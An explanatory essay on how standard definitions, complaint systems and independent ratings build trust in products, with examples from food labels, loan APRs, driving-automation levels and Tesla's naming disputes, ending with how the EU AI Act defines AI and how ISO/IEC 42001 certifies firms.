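# Standard definitions, complaint systems and independent ratings: how other industries build trust in new technology, and whether it works for AI

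## Why buyers of new technology need outside signals of quality

Customers often have no practical way to check the quality of what they buy. A shopper cannot taste whether a farmer used synthetic pesticides, and an airline passenger cannot inspect the engines. Industries and governments have developed three main ways to help them. Standard definitions fix what a term such as "organic" means. Complaint systems let users report harm to a body that can act on it. Independent ratings, such as crash-test stars for cars, come from someone who neither makes nor sells the product. All three have a long history in industries such as food, lending, aviation and car-making, and lawmakers, researchers and companies are now trying them on artificial intelligence (AI).

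Standard definitions, complaint systems and independent ratings can make people more willing to rely on a product and can make the product more trustworthy, but either effect can occur without the other. A reassuring seal on a bad product raises confidence without improving the product. A factory inspection may improve a product, but it won't raise customers' confidence if they never hear about it.

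### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"*, by the economist George Akerlof (1970), gives the standard account of what goes wrong when sellers know more than buyers. It uses the example of used cars, where "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) awarded Akerlof a share of that year's economics prize, it called the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

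In Akerlof's example, with his numbers scaled up to dollars, used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car should therefore be sold, but only the owner knows what a particular car is worth. If buyers offer $1,000, owners of better cars keep them. The cars left on sale are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers would lose money on average by paying $1,000. If they lower the offer to $750, more owners withdraw their cars, and the remaining ones are worth an average of only about $563 to buyers. The same happens at any price *p*, because the cars on sale are worth an average of *p*/2 to their owners and 3*p*/4 to buyers, which is always less than *p*. Nobody trades, even though selling every car would produce an average gain of $500 per car.

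The market collapses because owners know more than buyers. If owners knew as little as buyers, they would value a random car at $1,000, buyers would value it at $1,500, and the sale would go through.

Akerlof chose used cars as a clear example rather than a realistic one, and people do buy them. His more lasting point is that when buyers judge each product by the market average, a seller who raises quality improves every competitor's reputation and keeps little of the reward, so average quality tends to fall. Dishonest sellers also harm society beyond the customers they cheat, because they drive honest firms out of business. With a new technology, buyers may not even have a reliable idea of the average quality.

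### Search, experience and credence goods

How badly a market suffers depends on when buyers can find out what they have bought, so economists sort product attributes by when buyers can judge them. Buyers can check search attributes, such as price and size, before purchase. They learn about experience attributes, such as the taste of canned tuna, by using the product. They cannot judge credence attributes even after use. Golan, Kuchler and Mitchell (2001) point out in *Economics of Food Labeling* that no consumer can tell by inspecting a can of tuna whether the catch harmed dolphins.

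A credence good, broadly defined, is a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the category in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two senses in which economists have since used the term, both covered by the broad definition. The first applies to expert services. For example, a driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether a cheaper repair would have fixed it. The second applies to attributes such as organic farming, where the buyer knows what to ask for but cannot see whether the seller supplied it.

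The hidden knowledge has measurable effects. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study of seven major surgical operations, which found that an average person was a third more likely to undergo one than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Physicians could judge the advice they were given, and their family members lived with someone who could.

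Most products mix all three kinds of attribute. A car, a medicine and a chatbot (a program that answers questions in conversation) divide roughly like this:

| Product | Buyer can judge before purchase | Buyer can judge in use | Buyer cannot judge even after use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Price, size, colour | Comfort, fuel use, breakdowns | Protection in a serious crash |
| Medicine | Price, tablet or liquid | Relief of a symptom, common side effects | Purity, rare harms, illnesses prevented |
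| Chatbot | Price, advertised features | Speed, tone, answers the user can check | Accuracy of other answers, handling of private data, behaviour in rare situations |

Which category a product falls into depends on the user. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code soon learns whether it works, so the code is an experience good. For someone who asks the same chatbot whether two drugs are safe together, the answer is a credence good unless they also ask a pharmacist. Experience can also mislead. Many people recover without treatment, so feeling better after taking a pill is weak evidence that it worked. A chatbot's provider can also change the underlying model after a customer has formed an opinion of it, and that opinion is then based on the old version.

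### How far sellers can solve the problem themselves

Sellers of good products have good reason to prove their quality, and economists have asked whether that is enough to inform buyers. Akerlof listed guarantees, which shift the risk of a bad purchase to the seller, and brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by not buying from the brand again. Sceptical buyers can also learn from what a seller leaves out. Golan and colleagues give the example of a sealed box labelled "at least three oranges". A sensible buyer assumes it holds exactly three, because a seller with four would have said so and charged more. By the same logic, the maker of the best product discloses its quality, then the maker of the next best does, until only the makers of the worst products disclose nothing.

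This reasoning holds only if buyers can believe producers' claims, and it has other gaps. When every product in a category shares a defect, no producer gains by mentioning it. Golan and colleagues give the example of cholesterol in eggs, and a tendency of all chatbots to invent facts would be another. Practice has not closely matched the theory either. In 1992–93, when nutrition labels were still voluntary in the United States, researchers found labels on almost all salted snacks, cereals, yogurts and margarine spreads, whatever their nutritional profile. The presence of a label therefore did little to help shoppers pick the healthier product.

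Price is a poor guide to quality too. A review published by NIST, the US standards agency, covered studies that compared prices with test scores from consumer magazines. The average correlation between price and score was 0.36 for products tested in 1960–67 and 0.27 for 1970–77, where 1 means that more expensive products always score better and 0 means no relation.

Whether a market for credence goods keeps sellers honest depends on what theorists assume. Dulleck and Kerschbamer showed that a market can make honesty profitable if customers are alike, taking a diagnosis to another expert is impractical, and buyers can either verify the work or hold the seller liable for a bad result. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, modelled customers who differ in patience and in the cost of shopping around, and who cannot assess the service before or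 after buying it. Some fraud always persists in their model.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested this in a laboratory experiment with 936 participants. Buyers knew the prices of a high-quality and a low-quality service, but only sellers knew which one a buyer needed. The experimenters varied whether sellers had to provide a sufficient service (liability), whether they had to charge for the service they had actually provided (verifiability), whether buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds (reputation), and whether buyers could choose among sellers (competition). Liability made a large difference, verifiability made a small one at best, and reputation had little influence. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability sellers still frequently supplied less than the buyer needed. The experiment had no courts, journalists or expert reviewers, so it does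 not rule out a useful role for outside information. But it is evidence against relying on repeat custom and competition alone, and the large effect of liability is a high standard for any scheme that informs buyers without making sellers answerable.

### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

Much of the public discussion treats trust as the goal. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the most widely used definition of trust, the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting person expects the other party to do something important, and accepts the risk whether or not they can monitor or control that party. Trust in a product is therefore a person's willingness to rely on a product or firm they cannot fully check or control.

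Trustworthiness is how much the product or firm actually deserves that reliance. Mayer and colleagues trace it to ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles that person accepts). They also stress that trust is specific to a domain. For example, a colleague may be excellent at analysis but the wrong person to call an important customer. However, their model concerns trustworthiness as the trusting person perceives it, so a firm can gain trust by improving its product or only the impression it makes.

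Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, extended the idea to machines. They consider trust appropriate when it is calibrated, meaning that it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted its navigation system and did not intervene when it malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers because they distrusted them, and so lost the benefits. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes both problems in automated driving, where a distrustful driver gives up a safer journey and an overtrusting one endangers other people.

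Lee and See also judge trust by its resolution, which is how finely it distinguishes better systems from worse ones. Someone who trusts every chatbot moderately may have the right level of trust on average but still have no basis for choosing among them.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, measured these errors in a simulated lemons market for AI. Participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and could decide each case alone or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Without information about quality, people used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Many kept delegating even in markets full of lemons, which buyers in Akerlof's model would abandon.

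When participants saw each system's accuracy score but not a second quality score, they avoided bad systems far more often. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling of the number of bad systems. The overall rate of delegation did not change, so a survey of how much people used AI would not have detected the benefit. Even participants who saw both scores delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and their results were about 20% worse than if they had always delegated. Unlike buyers of real credence goods, participants got true scores for free and learned afterwards how well a system had done.

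### What a label is worth

Caswell (1998) writes in *How Labeling of Safety and Process Attributes Affects Markets for Food* that a truthful label turns a credence attribute into a search attribute. A shopper can read "organic" on the packet instead of visiting the farm. Buyers can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to work out how much to believe the label given how often the certifier makes mistakes.

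Take 1,000 products, half of them good, and a certifier who passes 90% of the good ones. That makes 450 good products with a label. If the certifier also passes 20% of the bad ones, another 100 products carry the same label, and the chance that a labelled product is good is 450 out of 550, or 82%. If 70% of the bad ones pass, the labelled group includes 350 bad products, and the chance drops to 450 out of 800, or 56%. A buyer with no label to go on already had a 50% chance. In general:

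P(good | pass) = P(pass | good) × P(good) ÷ [P(pass | good) × P(good) + P(pass | bad) × P(bad)]

The two certifiers treat good products identically, and their labels look the same in a shop. A buyer who mistakes the lax certifier's label for the strict one's will trust the product 26 percentage points too much. Certifiers that depend on fees from the firms they judge have a motive to become more lax.

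How much a buyer can rely on a label also depends on the share of products that are good. If only 10% are good, as might happen early in a new market, a product that passes the strict certifier has a 33% chance of being good. The label more than triples the buyer's chance of getting a good product, but two in three labelled products are still bad.

A certifier's strictness also affects producers' incentives. Under the strict certifier, a firm that turns a bad product into a good one raises its chance of passing from 20% to 90%. Under the lax certifier, the chance rises only from 70% to 90%, a much smaller reward for the same work. A lax label therefore misinforms buyers and gives firms little reason to improve.

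### The three mechanisms and their neighbours

A standard definition gives a term an agreed meaning, with criteria anyone can use to check whether the term may be applied to a product. A complaint system lets users report harm to a body that can provide redress, publish the report or investigate. Incident reports are similar, but a firm, professional or observer files them about a failure or near miss, whether or not a user has complained. An independent rating is a public grade given to a product or firm by a body that neither makes nor sells the product.

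Certification is like a rating with only two grades. A certifier states whether a product, process or firm meets a stated standard, and a certification label or seal shows users that it passed. Buyers can rarely judge the certifier either, so a higher body may examine and approve it. This is called accreditation. For instance, under US rules that FindLaw reproduces, the Department of Agriculture assesses certification bodies against an international standard for their work.

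Licensing, liability and advertising address the same problem in other ways. A licence is permission to sell, so buyers can't choose an unlicensed product, whereas they can still choose one with a poor rating. Liability makes the seller pay after harm and can protect a customer who never read a label. Advertising is the seller's own description of the product, and Golan and colleagues expect a profit-seeking firm to add a message to its packaging only if the message earns more than it costs. These approaches overlap in practice, since firms advertise their seals and some complaint bodies award compensation much as a court would.

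Standard definitions, complaint systems and independent ratings work poorly on their own. Without a standard definition, a rater has only an opinion, and a dissatisfied customer cannot show that the seller broke a promise. A report from the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service describes how the department approved "raised without antibiotics" claims on meat but let each company decide what the words meant. The department's approval made the competing labels more credible, but shoppers could not tell how the products differed.

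A definition needs a test that someone can carry out. In their 2001 study, also for the USDA Economic Research Service, Golan and colleagues considered a rule allowing no trace of biotech ingredients in cooking oil. They concluded that such a standard would become meaningless because the tests of the time could not have confirmed compliance. Enforcement matters too, because a false claim is less tempting when detection is likely and the penalty is heavy.

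Complaints help reveal what share of bad products a certifier passes, which a test before sale cannot show. Nobody can tell from a seal whether that share is 20% or 70%. It becomes clear only as people use the certified products and some of them report what went wrong.

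## Standard definitions in food, lending and cars

A certifier can pass or fail a product only after someone has defined the word on its label. An identity definition determines which products may use a name, such as "organic" or "peanut butter". A measure gives every seller the same way to calculate a number, such as the yearly cost of a loan. A scale sorts products into ordered classes, such as the six levels engineers use to classify a car's driving features.

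### Organic food and peanut butter

The US Department of Agriculture lets a company call a food "organic" if at least 95% of its ingredients, excluding water and salt, are organic. A crop counts as organic only if the farmer kept banned pesticides and fertilisers off the land for three years before the harvest.

Nobody can tell by looking at a carrot how its field was farmed over the past three years, so the rules tie the word "organic" to things an inspector can check. A certifier visits each farm every year and checks its records. Each year, certifiers must also test for pesticide residues at 5% or more of the operations they certify, and a farmer cannot sell produce as organic if the residue exceeds 5% of the limit for ordinary food. A company that knowingly misuses the word can be fined more than $20,000 for each violation.

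An enforceable definition needs a criterion that an outsider can observe, a procedure for checking it, and a penalty for misuse. The "raised without antibiotics" claims on meat lacked a shared criterion.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further with standards of identity, which are legal recipes for foods sold under their common names. Peanut butter must be at least 90% peanuts by weight. Manufacturers wanted 87%, and the dispute lasted from 1959 until 1970, when a federal court upheld the FDA's figure. Shoppers benefit from the standard without knowing this history, because a company that uses fewer peanuts has to call its spread something else.

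### The annual percentage rate

Lenders can describe the same loan with very different interest rates. Since the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, US lenders have had to state an annual percentage rate (APR), which they must all calculate the same way.

Suppose someone wants to borrow $1,000 and repay it in 12 equal monthly instalments. Lender A advertises 10% interest. It adds $100 to the loan and divides the total by 12, so the borrower pays $91.67 a month. Lender B advertises 15%, but charges interest only on what the borrower still owes, which makes the payment $90.26 a month. It also deducts a $10 fee from the loan upfront, so the borrower receives $990. The advertised rates make lender A look much cheaper.

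To find the APR, the lender looks for the monthly rate *r* at which the payments *P*, discounted for the time the borrower has to wait before making them, add up to the amount the borrower received:

amount received = *P*/(1 + *r*) + *P*/(1 + *r*)² + … + *P*/(1 + *r*)¹²

The APR is 12 × *r*. For lender A, *r* is about 1.50% and the APR is 18.0%. For lender B, *r* is about 1.41% and the APR is 16.9%, so lender B is cheaper. Lender A's "10%" was misleading because the lender charged interest on the full $1,000 for the whole year, even though the borrower had repaid about half of it after six months.

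The APR is unusually easy to enforce. Anyone with the loan papers and a spreadsheet can check it, the law allows an error of only one-eighth of a percentage point on an ordinary loan, and borrowers can sue. But it is an incomplete guide to cost because, for example, it leaves out late fees and assumes the loan runs its full term. If lender B's customer repaid after two months, the $10 fee would cover a much shorter loan, and the true yearly cost would be higher.

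*Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation, and Market Outcomes* (Stango and Zinman, 2011) examines whether enforcement of the disclosure rules affected what people paid for loans. Some households badly underestimate the interest rate implied by a loan's monthly payments. These households paid higher rates than others when they borrowed from lenders that faced weak enforcement. The gap was smaller where enforcement was stronger.

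### Six levels of driving automation

Cars needed a scale because carmakers automate driving piece by piece. SAE International, an association of engineers, first published its standard J3016 in 2014. The current version, which SAE wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). It sorts features by how the system and the human share the work of driving:

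| Level | Name | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | At most warns or intervenes briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Does all the driving in set conditions | Stays ready to take over on request |
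| 4 | High Driving Automation | Does all the driving in set conditions and handles its own failures | Need not take over in those conditions |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Does the same wherever a human could drive | Need not take over |

The largest change in responsibility comes between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may steer, brake and accelerate for an hour without help, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver and has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3, that person can stop watching until the system signals them to take over. ISO/SAE give the example of a feature that drives in heavy traffic on a motorway.

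A level applies to a feature rather than the whole car, so the same car may operate at Level 2 on one road and Level 4 on another. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scale because it intervenes only for a moment.

The levels describe the roles that the designers intended for the human and the system, regardless of what either actually does, so they are not grades of quality. A Level 4 feature remains Level 4 even if it is unreliable, just as someone who stops paying attention is still the driver. J3016 has no equivalent of the organic inspector's residue test because road trials could not establish what a company's engineers intended. How well a feature works has to be measured by crash tests and other ratings. The standard also carries no penalty, since its use is "entirely voluntary".

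### How committees agree on a standard

SAE relies on more than 9,000 volunteer engineers and other professionals to write and maintain its standards. They take part as individuals and do not formally represent their employers. ISO works through national standards bodies, each of which can join technical committees that interest it. The two organisations developed the 2021 text of J3016 through a joint working group they had formed in 2018, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE Updates J3016 Standard for Automated Driving Systems* (2021).

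SAE's rule on individual participation prevents a carmaker from telling a delegate how to vote, but engineers can still prefer definitions that suit the products they know best.

*Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) compares how five other fields set their standards. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, ran the project with the Center for a New American Security. In 2022 they invited speakers to explain standards in banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green building and medical devices to a group from companies, universities, nonprofits and governments. Much of the evidence is testimony from insiders, and it is stronger on how standards come about than on how much harm they prevent.

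Workplace safety standards can be slow to develop. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator, follows a seven-stage procedure that includes public comment. Speakers told the workshop that it can take 10 to 12 years, and a government study found that standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average. Identifying the need for a standard can take three years by itself. OSHA relies on standards that consensus bodies have already developed. It also lets trade associations submit a joint opinion without naming the firms behind it, so companies can share what they know with less fear of liability. Workers or businesses still almost always challenge the finished standard in court because they consider it too lax or too strict.

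Private bodies can move faster than regulators. The US Green Building Council, a nonprofit, runs the LEED standard for environmentally friendly buildings and can update it without going through a regulator. Property developers adopted LEED before any law required it, partly because efficient buildings are cheaper to run, and the government later made it a baseline for its own buildings.

The evidence on LEED's results is mixed. Narayanan and colleagues cite research in which LEED buildings were responsible for 50% less greenhouse gas from water use than conventional buildings and 48% less from solid waste, but only 5% less from transport. Other work they cite found a weaker link between LEED and environmental outcomes than people had assumed. Developers also had commercial reasons to save energy anyway, so no one can be sure how much of the improvement LEED caused.

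The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, sets a range for the debt that the most important banks may use as a cushion against failure. The range was meant to give banks flexibility, but according to the workshop's speaker, they typically choose the riskiest position it allows because that is the most profitable. A committee that writes a range into a standard should expect most firms to choose one end of it.

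Banking also offers an example of a penalty without a fine. Three times a year, the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Of the 98 countries it had listed, 72 had made enough reforms to come off. Besides the embarrassment of being listed, the worst offenders face extra checks from the task force's members.

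### What carmakers call their driver assistance

Few car buyers read J3016, but they see the names carmakers choose. AAA, the US motoring organisation, found as many as 20 names for a single driver-assistance feature, according to RVing USA's *Standardized Naming Of Driver Assistance Systems Proposed*. Some form of driver-assistance technology was available in 93% of new vehicles.

A name can change what drivers expect. Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that US insurers fund, surveyed about 2,000 drivers for *What's in a Name?* (2020). He gave them the names of five Level 2 systems without identifying the carmakers. For "Autopilot", Tesla's name for its system, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with no more than 33% for any of the other four names. Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Some respondents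 had probably heard of Autopilot before, so their answers may reflect its reputation as well as its name.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety avoided that problem in a 2020 experiment by inventing two names for one real system. People told about "AutonoDrive" were more likely to overestimate its abilities than those told about "DriveAssist". But the AutonoDrive briefing also stressed the system's benefits, while the DriveAssist briefing stressed its limits. The experiment is therefore good evidence that marketing as a whole creates overtrust, but weaker evidence that the name alone does.

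Safety and consumer groups responded with a common list of terms. In November 2019, AAA, Consumer Reports, the market-research firm J.D. Power and the National Safety Council were urging carmakers and journalists to adopt it (Insurance Journal, 2019). The list used plain terms such as "lane keeping assistance", and "active driving assistance" for the kind of system that carmakers sell under names like Autopilot. SAE and PAVE, an educational group for automated vehicles, joined them for a later version, *Clearing the Confusion* (AAA, Consumer Reports, J.D. Power, National Safety Council, PAVE and SAE, 2022).

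The list has a clear criterion, because each name describes what the feature does, but there is no penalty for using other names. Consumer Reports notes widespread industry support for consumer-friendly terms, but carmakers do not have to use them. Names still vary, and the National Academies' *Evaluating and Delivering Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education* (2025) includes tables of those in use so that instructors can work out which feature a driver is talking about.

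Tesla has been the main test of whether authorities can act against a misleading name. It introduced the name Autopilot in 2014 and Full Self-Driving Capability in 2016. Both products were Level 2, and J3016 lists "self-driving" among the terms engineers should avoid. In November 2023 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, accused Tesla of false advertising. Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names for years and had implicitly approved them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). It also claimed the case violated its right to free speech.

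An administrative judge heard the case in July 2025, sided with the DMV and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced a milder penalty that December. The department accepted the finding that both names were misleading, but it permanently shelved the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and it then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed in February 2026 that Tesla would keep its licences.

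In a complaint dated 13 February 2026, Tesla asked a court to overturn the DMV's decision, arguing that the agency had wrongly labelled it a false advertiser (Electrek, *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*).

Customers have had more trouble than the regulator. California buyers sued Tesla over its claim that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving, and a judge let thousands of them sue as a group. *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that a federal appeals court threw out that order in October 2026. The court held that the buyers could not show that all of them had seen the claim, and it did not decide whether the claim was false. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider. An APR avoids much of this difficulty because the law requires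 lenders to give the figure to every borrower.

Regulators have had the most influence where Tesla needed their permission to sell. In 2026 Tesla was seeking approval for its system across Europe, and Germany's transport ministry called the name "somewhat misleading", according to TechRadar's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe*. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reported that by October Tesla was using "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites but had kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its US site. Tesla had made the same change in China in May. Twelve years after Autopilot launched, American and European drivers both still had to supervise the car, but Tesla described their role differently.

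### Whether disclosure changes the product

A standard definition makes products more trustworthy only if companies change what they sell. The best evidence comes from food labelling, because researchers can measure both what shoppers buy and what the food contains.

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan et al., 2019) pooled 60 studies from 11 countries. Labelling cut people's energy intake by 6.6% and their fat intake by 10.6%, and raised their vegetable intake by 13.5%. In response to labelling, manufacturers cut the sodium in their products by 8.9% and the artificial trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease, by 64.3%.

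The striking trans-fat result rests on only three estimates, and the sodium result on four. Health campaigns and local bans on trans fat also put pressure on companies at around the same time, so labels may not be the only cause. Still, unlike a change in shoppers' choices, reformulation can help people who never read a label.

The design of a food label affects what people choose. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* (Song et al., 2021) combined 134 studies. Traffic-light labels, which use red, amber and green, multiplied the odds that people would choose a healthier product by 1.5. Warnings about a particular nutrient multiplied them by 3.6. A warning requires no comparison or arithmetic, which may explain the difference.

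Chile put such warnings into law in 2016, requiring manufacturers to print a black octagon on packaged food that exceeded a limit for sugar, sodium, saturated fat or energy. Reyes and colleagues (2020) compared products on sale before and after the law took effect and found that the share exceeding at least one limit fell from 51% to 44%. Chile also restricted advertising to children and sales in schools, so the label was only part of the pressure on manufacturers. A firm whose product was slightly over the limit for sugar had a strong reason to remove enough to avoid the label, but little reason to remove more. The banks in the CSET case similarly settled at the edge of their permitted range.

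Two gaps in the evidence limit how far these results generalise. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* (2023) reviewed 39 studies of how companies respond to labels, and 21 of them came from Australia and New Zealand. Researchers also know little about how long the effects last. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies* (2025), a model of obesity in England, assumed that nutrient warnings would cut the energy people buy in packaged food by 12.9% and, for lack of evidence either way, that the effect would never fade.

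### Whether definitions freeze early designs

Critics object that a definition preserves the product as it was when the definition was written. French dressing is an example. In 1950 the FDA required it to contain at least 35% vegetable oil, so a company with a lighter recipe could not call it just "French dressing". In 1998 a trade association asked the FDA to drop the standard, and the FDA did so in 2022. In July 2025 it moved to revoke 52 more standards of identity that it considered obsolete.

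One way to keep a standard from going out of date is to define what a product does and leave its design open. The French dressing standard was a recipe, so it went out of date when the recipe did. J3016 sorts features by who does which part of the driving, so a carmaker can switch from radar to cameras without changing a feature's level. The APR formula works equally well for types of loan that nobody offered in 1968.

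Another reply is that committees can revise their standards. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) describes a standard that began as shared vocabulary for engineers and later focused more on the human's role. SAE published this account of its own standard, so it is not an independent source, but the revision history partly supports it. The 2021 version kept the same six levels but added terms and clarified ones that readers often misunderstood, and ISO's catalogue lists the text as due for another revision.

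In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use J3016. They found that it matched neither what these groups understood nor what they needed to know. Drivers used the levels when choosing a car, although an engineering vocabulary is poorly suited to that purpose. But the researchers also concluded that a clearly better classification would be hard to produce. Revising the levels would also mean that buyers who had learned the old ones would have to learn new ones.

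Making a standard more flexible can also weaken it. The FDA lets many medical devices reach the market faster if they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Narayanan and colleagues describe how a manufacturer can make a series of small changes, each acceptable, and end up with a device quite different from the one that was tested. Regulators call this predicate creep. One proposed remedy is to ban comparisons with devices more than ten years old, but older devices tend to be simpler and better understood, so the ban could remove some of the safest points of comparison.

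The complaint that standards favour established firms is partly about money. Many laws refer to private standards that companies must buy, often for hundreds of dollars each. Britain's national standards body charges about $280 an hour to audit a medical-device maker's quality management. Such costs may strain a start-up but hardly affect a large manufacturer. OSHA's consultation programme gives small businesses free advice and suspends routine enforcement inspections while they fix the problems it finds, and a $180 annual membership of a professional society can include access to standards. These measures make standards cheaper to follow, but they do less to help a small firm influence them, because a large company can more easily spare an engineer for years of committee meetings.

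## Definitions and standards for AI products

Shoppers learn something about how a farmer grew carrots from the word "organic" on the bag, but they learn much less about a piece of software from the word "AI". Governments largely agree on what an AI system is, but they wrote their definitions to settle which products their laws and policies cover, so a product can meet all of them and still work badly.

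### What counts as an AI system

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, wrote the definition of an AI system that many governments have copied. Its 2019 version described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue objectives set by humans. Member countries approved a revision in November 2023, according to the OECD (2024). The revision allows for objectives that a system picks up from its training data, adds "content" to the list of outputs, and requires the system to infer from its input how to produce those outputs.

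ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have their own definition of an AI system in ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 vocabulary standard. It covers engineered systems that produce outputs such as forecasts or recommendations for human-defined objectives. Read literally, that includes a spreadsheet that forecasts next month's sales. Neither the OECD nor ISO penalises anyone for misusing the term.

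The boundary matters more in the European Union, because its AI Act applies only to systems that meet the definition in Article 3, which closely follows the OECD's. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split that definition into seven elements. The table below applies them to a spreadsheet formula that forecasts sales by adding 5% to last year's figure, a spam filter trained on emails people have marked as spam or not spam, and a software agent. A software agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as booking a trip, by operating other software.

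| Element | Spreadsheet formula | Spam filter | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on a machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has some autonomy | Doubtful, since a person specified the calculation exactly | Yes | Yes |
| May adapt after release | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Has explicit or implicit objectives | Arguably | Yes, to sort mail correctly | Yes, to complete the task |
| Infers how to generate outputs | No, a person wrote the rule | Yes, from the marked emails | Yes, from its training data |
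| Produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Yes, a forecast | Yes, a decision about each email | Yes, text and decisions |
| Can influence its surroundings | Yes, if someone acts on the forecast | Yes, it moves mail | Yes, it spends money |

Most cases depend on whether the system makes inferences. The Commission includes systems that learned from data and systems that reason from knowledge encoded by experts, but excludes software that only executes rules written by people. The definition therefore covers a spam filter trained on data but not one that simply blocks every email containing the word "lottery". Users might not be able to tell the two filters apart, so even whether a product is AI can be a credence attribute.

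The boundary is less clear for older techniques. The Commission excludes systems that speed up or approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression", which fit a simple formula to past data. Engineers can build a spam filter with logistic regression, and it is unclear whether the Commission's spam-filter example or its exclusion would then apply. The Commission lists search methods among AI techniques but excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by fixed rules. It also treats many years of established use as a sign that a technique is only basic data processing, so a method could stop counting as AI as it ages.

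The law firm Matheson complained in *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition of an “AI system”* that the guidelines did not give businesses the legal certainty they had hoped for. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer on what counts as an AI system.

A software agent clearly counts as an AI system under the EU AI Act, but so does a spam filter, so the label does not distinguish them. The Act has no equivalent of J3016's levels for how much a system does without supervision. It imposes duties mainly according to use, with the heaviest on "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. Companies that break the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover,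 but these fines do not cover how a company uses the word "AI". Some lawmakers define a narrower product instead, as New York City did for automated hiring tools.

### Certifying a firm and certifying a product

A product standard sets requirements for the thing the customer buys. To test a bicycle helmet sold in the United States, a laboratory fits it to a dummy head, drops it onto an anvil and checks that the impact on the head stays below a set limit.

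A management-system standard sets requirements for how a firm runs itself. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. A firm that follows it must adopt an AI policy, decide who is responsible for what, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, monitor the results and correct problems. To certify a firm, an outside auditor examines its records and interviews staff. The certificate lasts three years, and the auditor normally returns every year during that time.

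The firm sets many of its own targets. Suppose two companies sell chatbots that answer questions about medicines, and each tests its product on the same 1,000 questions. Company A accepts an error rate of up to 1% and company B accepts up to 10%. An auditor may challenge B's reasons for its limit. But if B has justified the limit, run the tests and acted on the results, both companies can hold the certificate, even if B's chatbot gives 100 wrong answers and A's gives ten.

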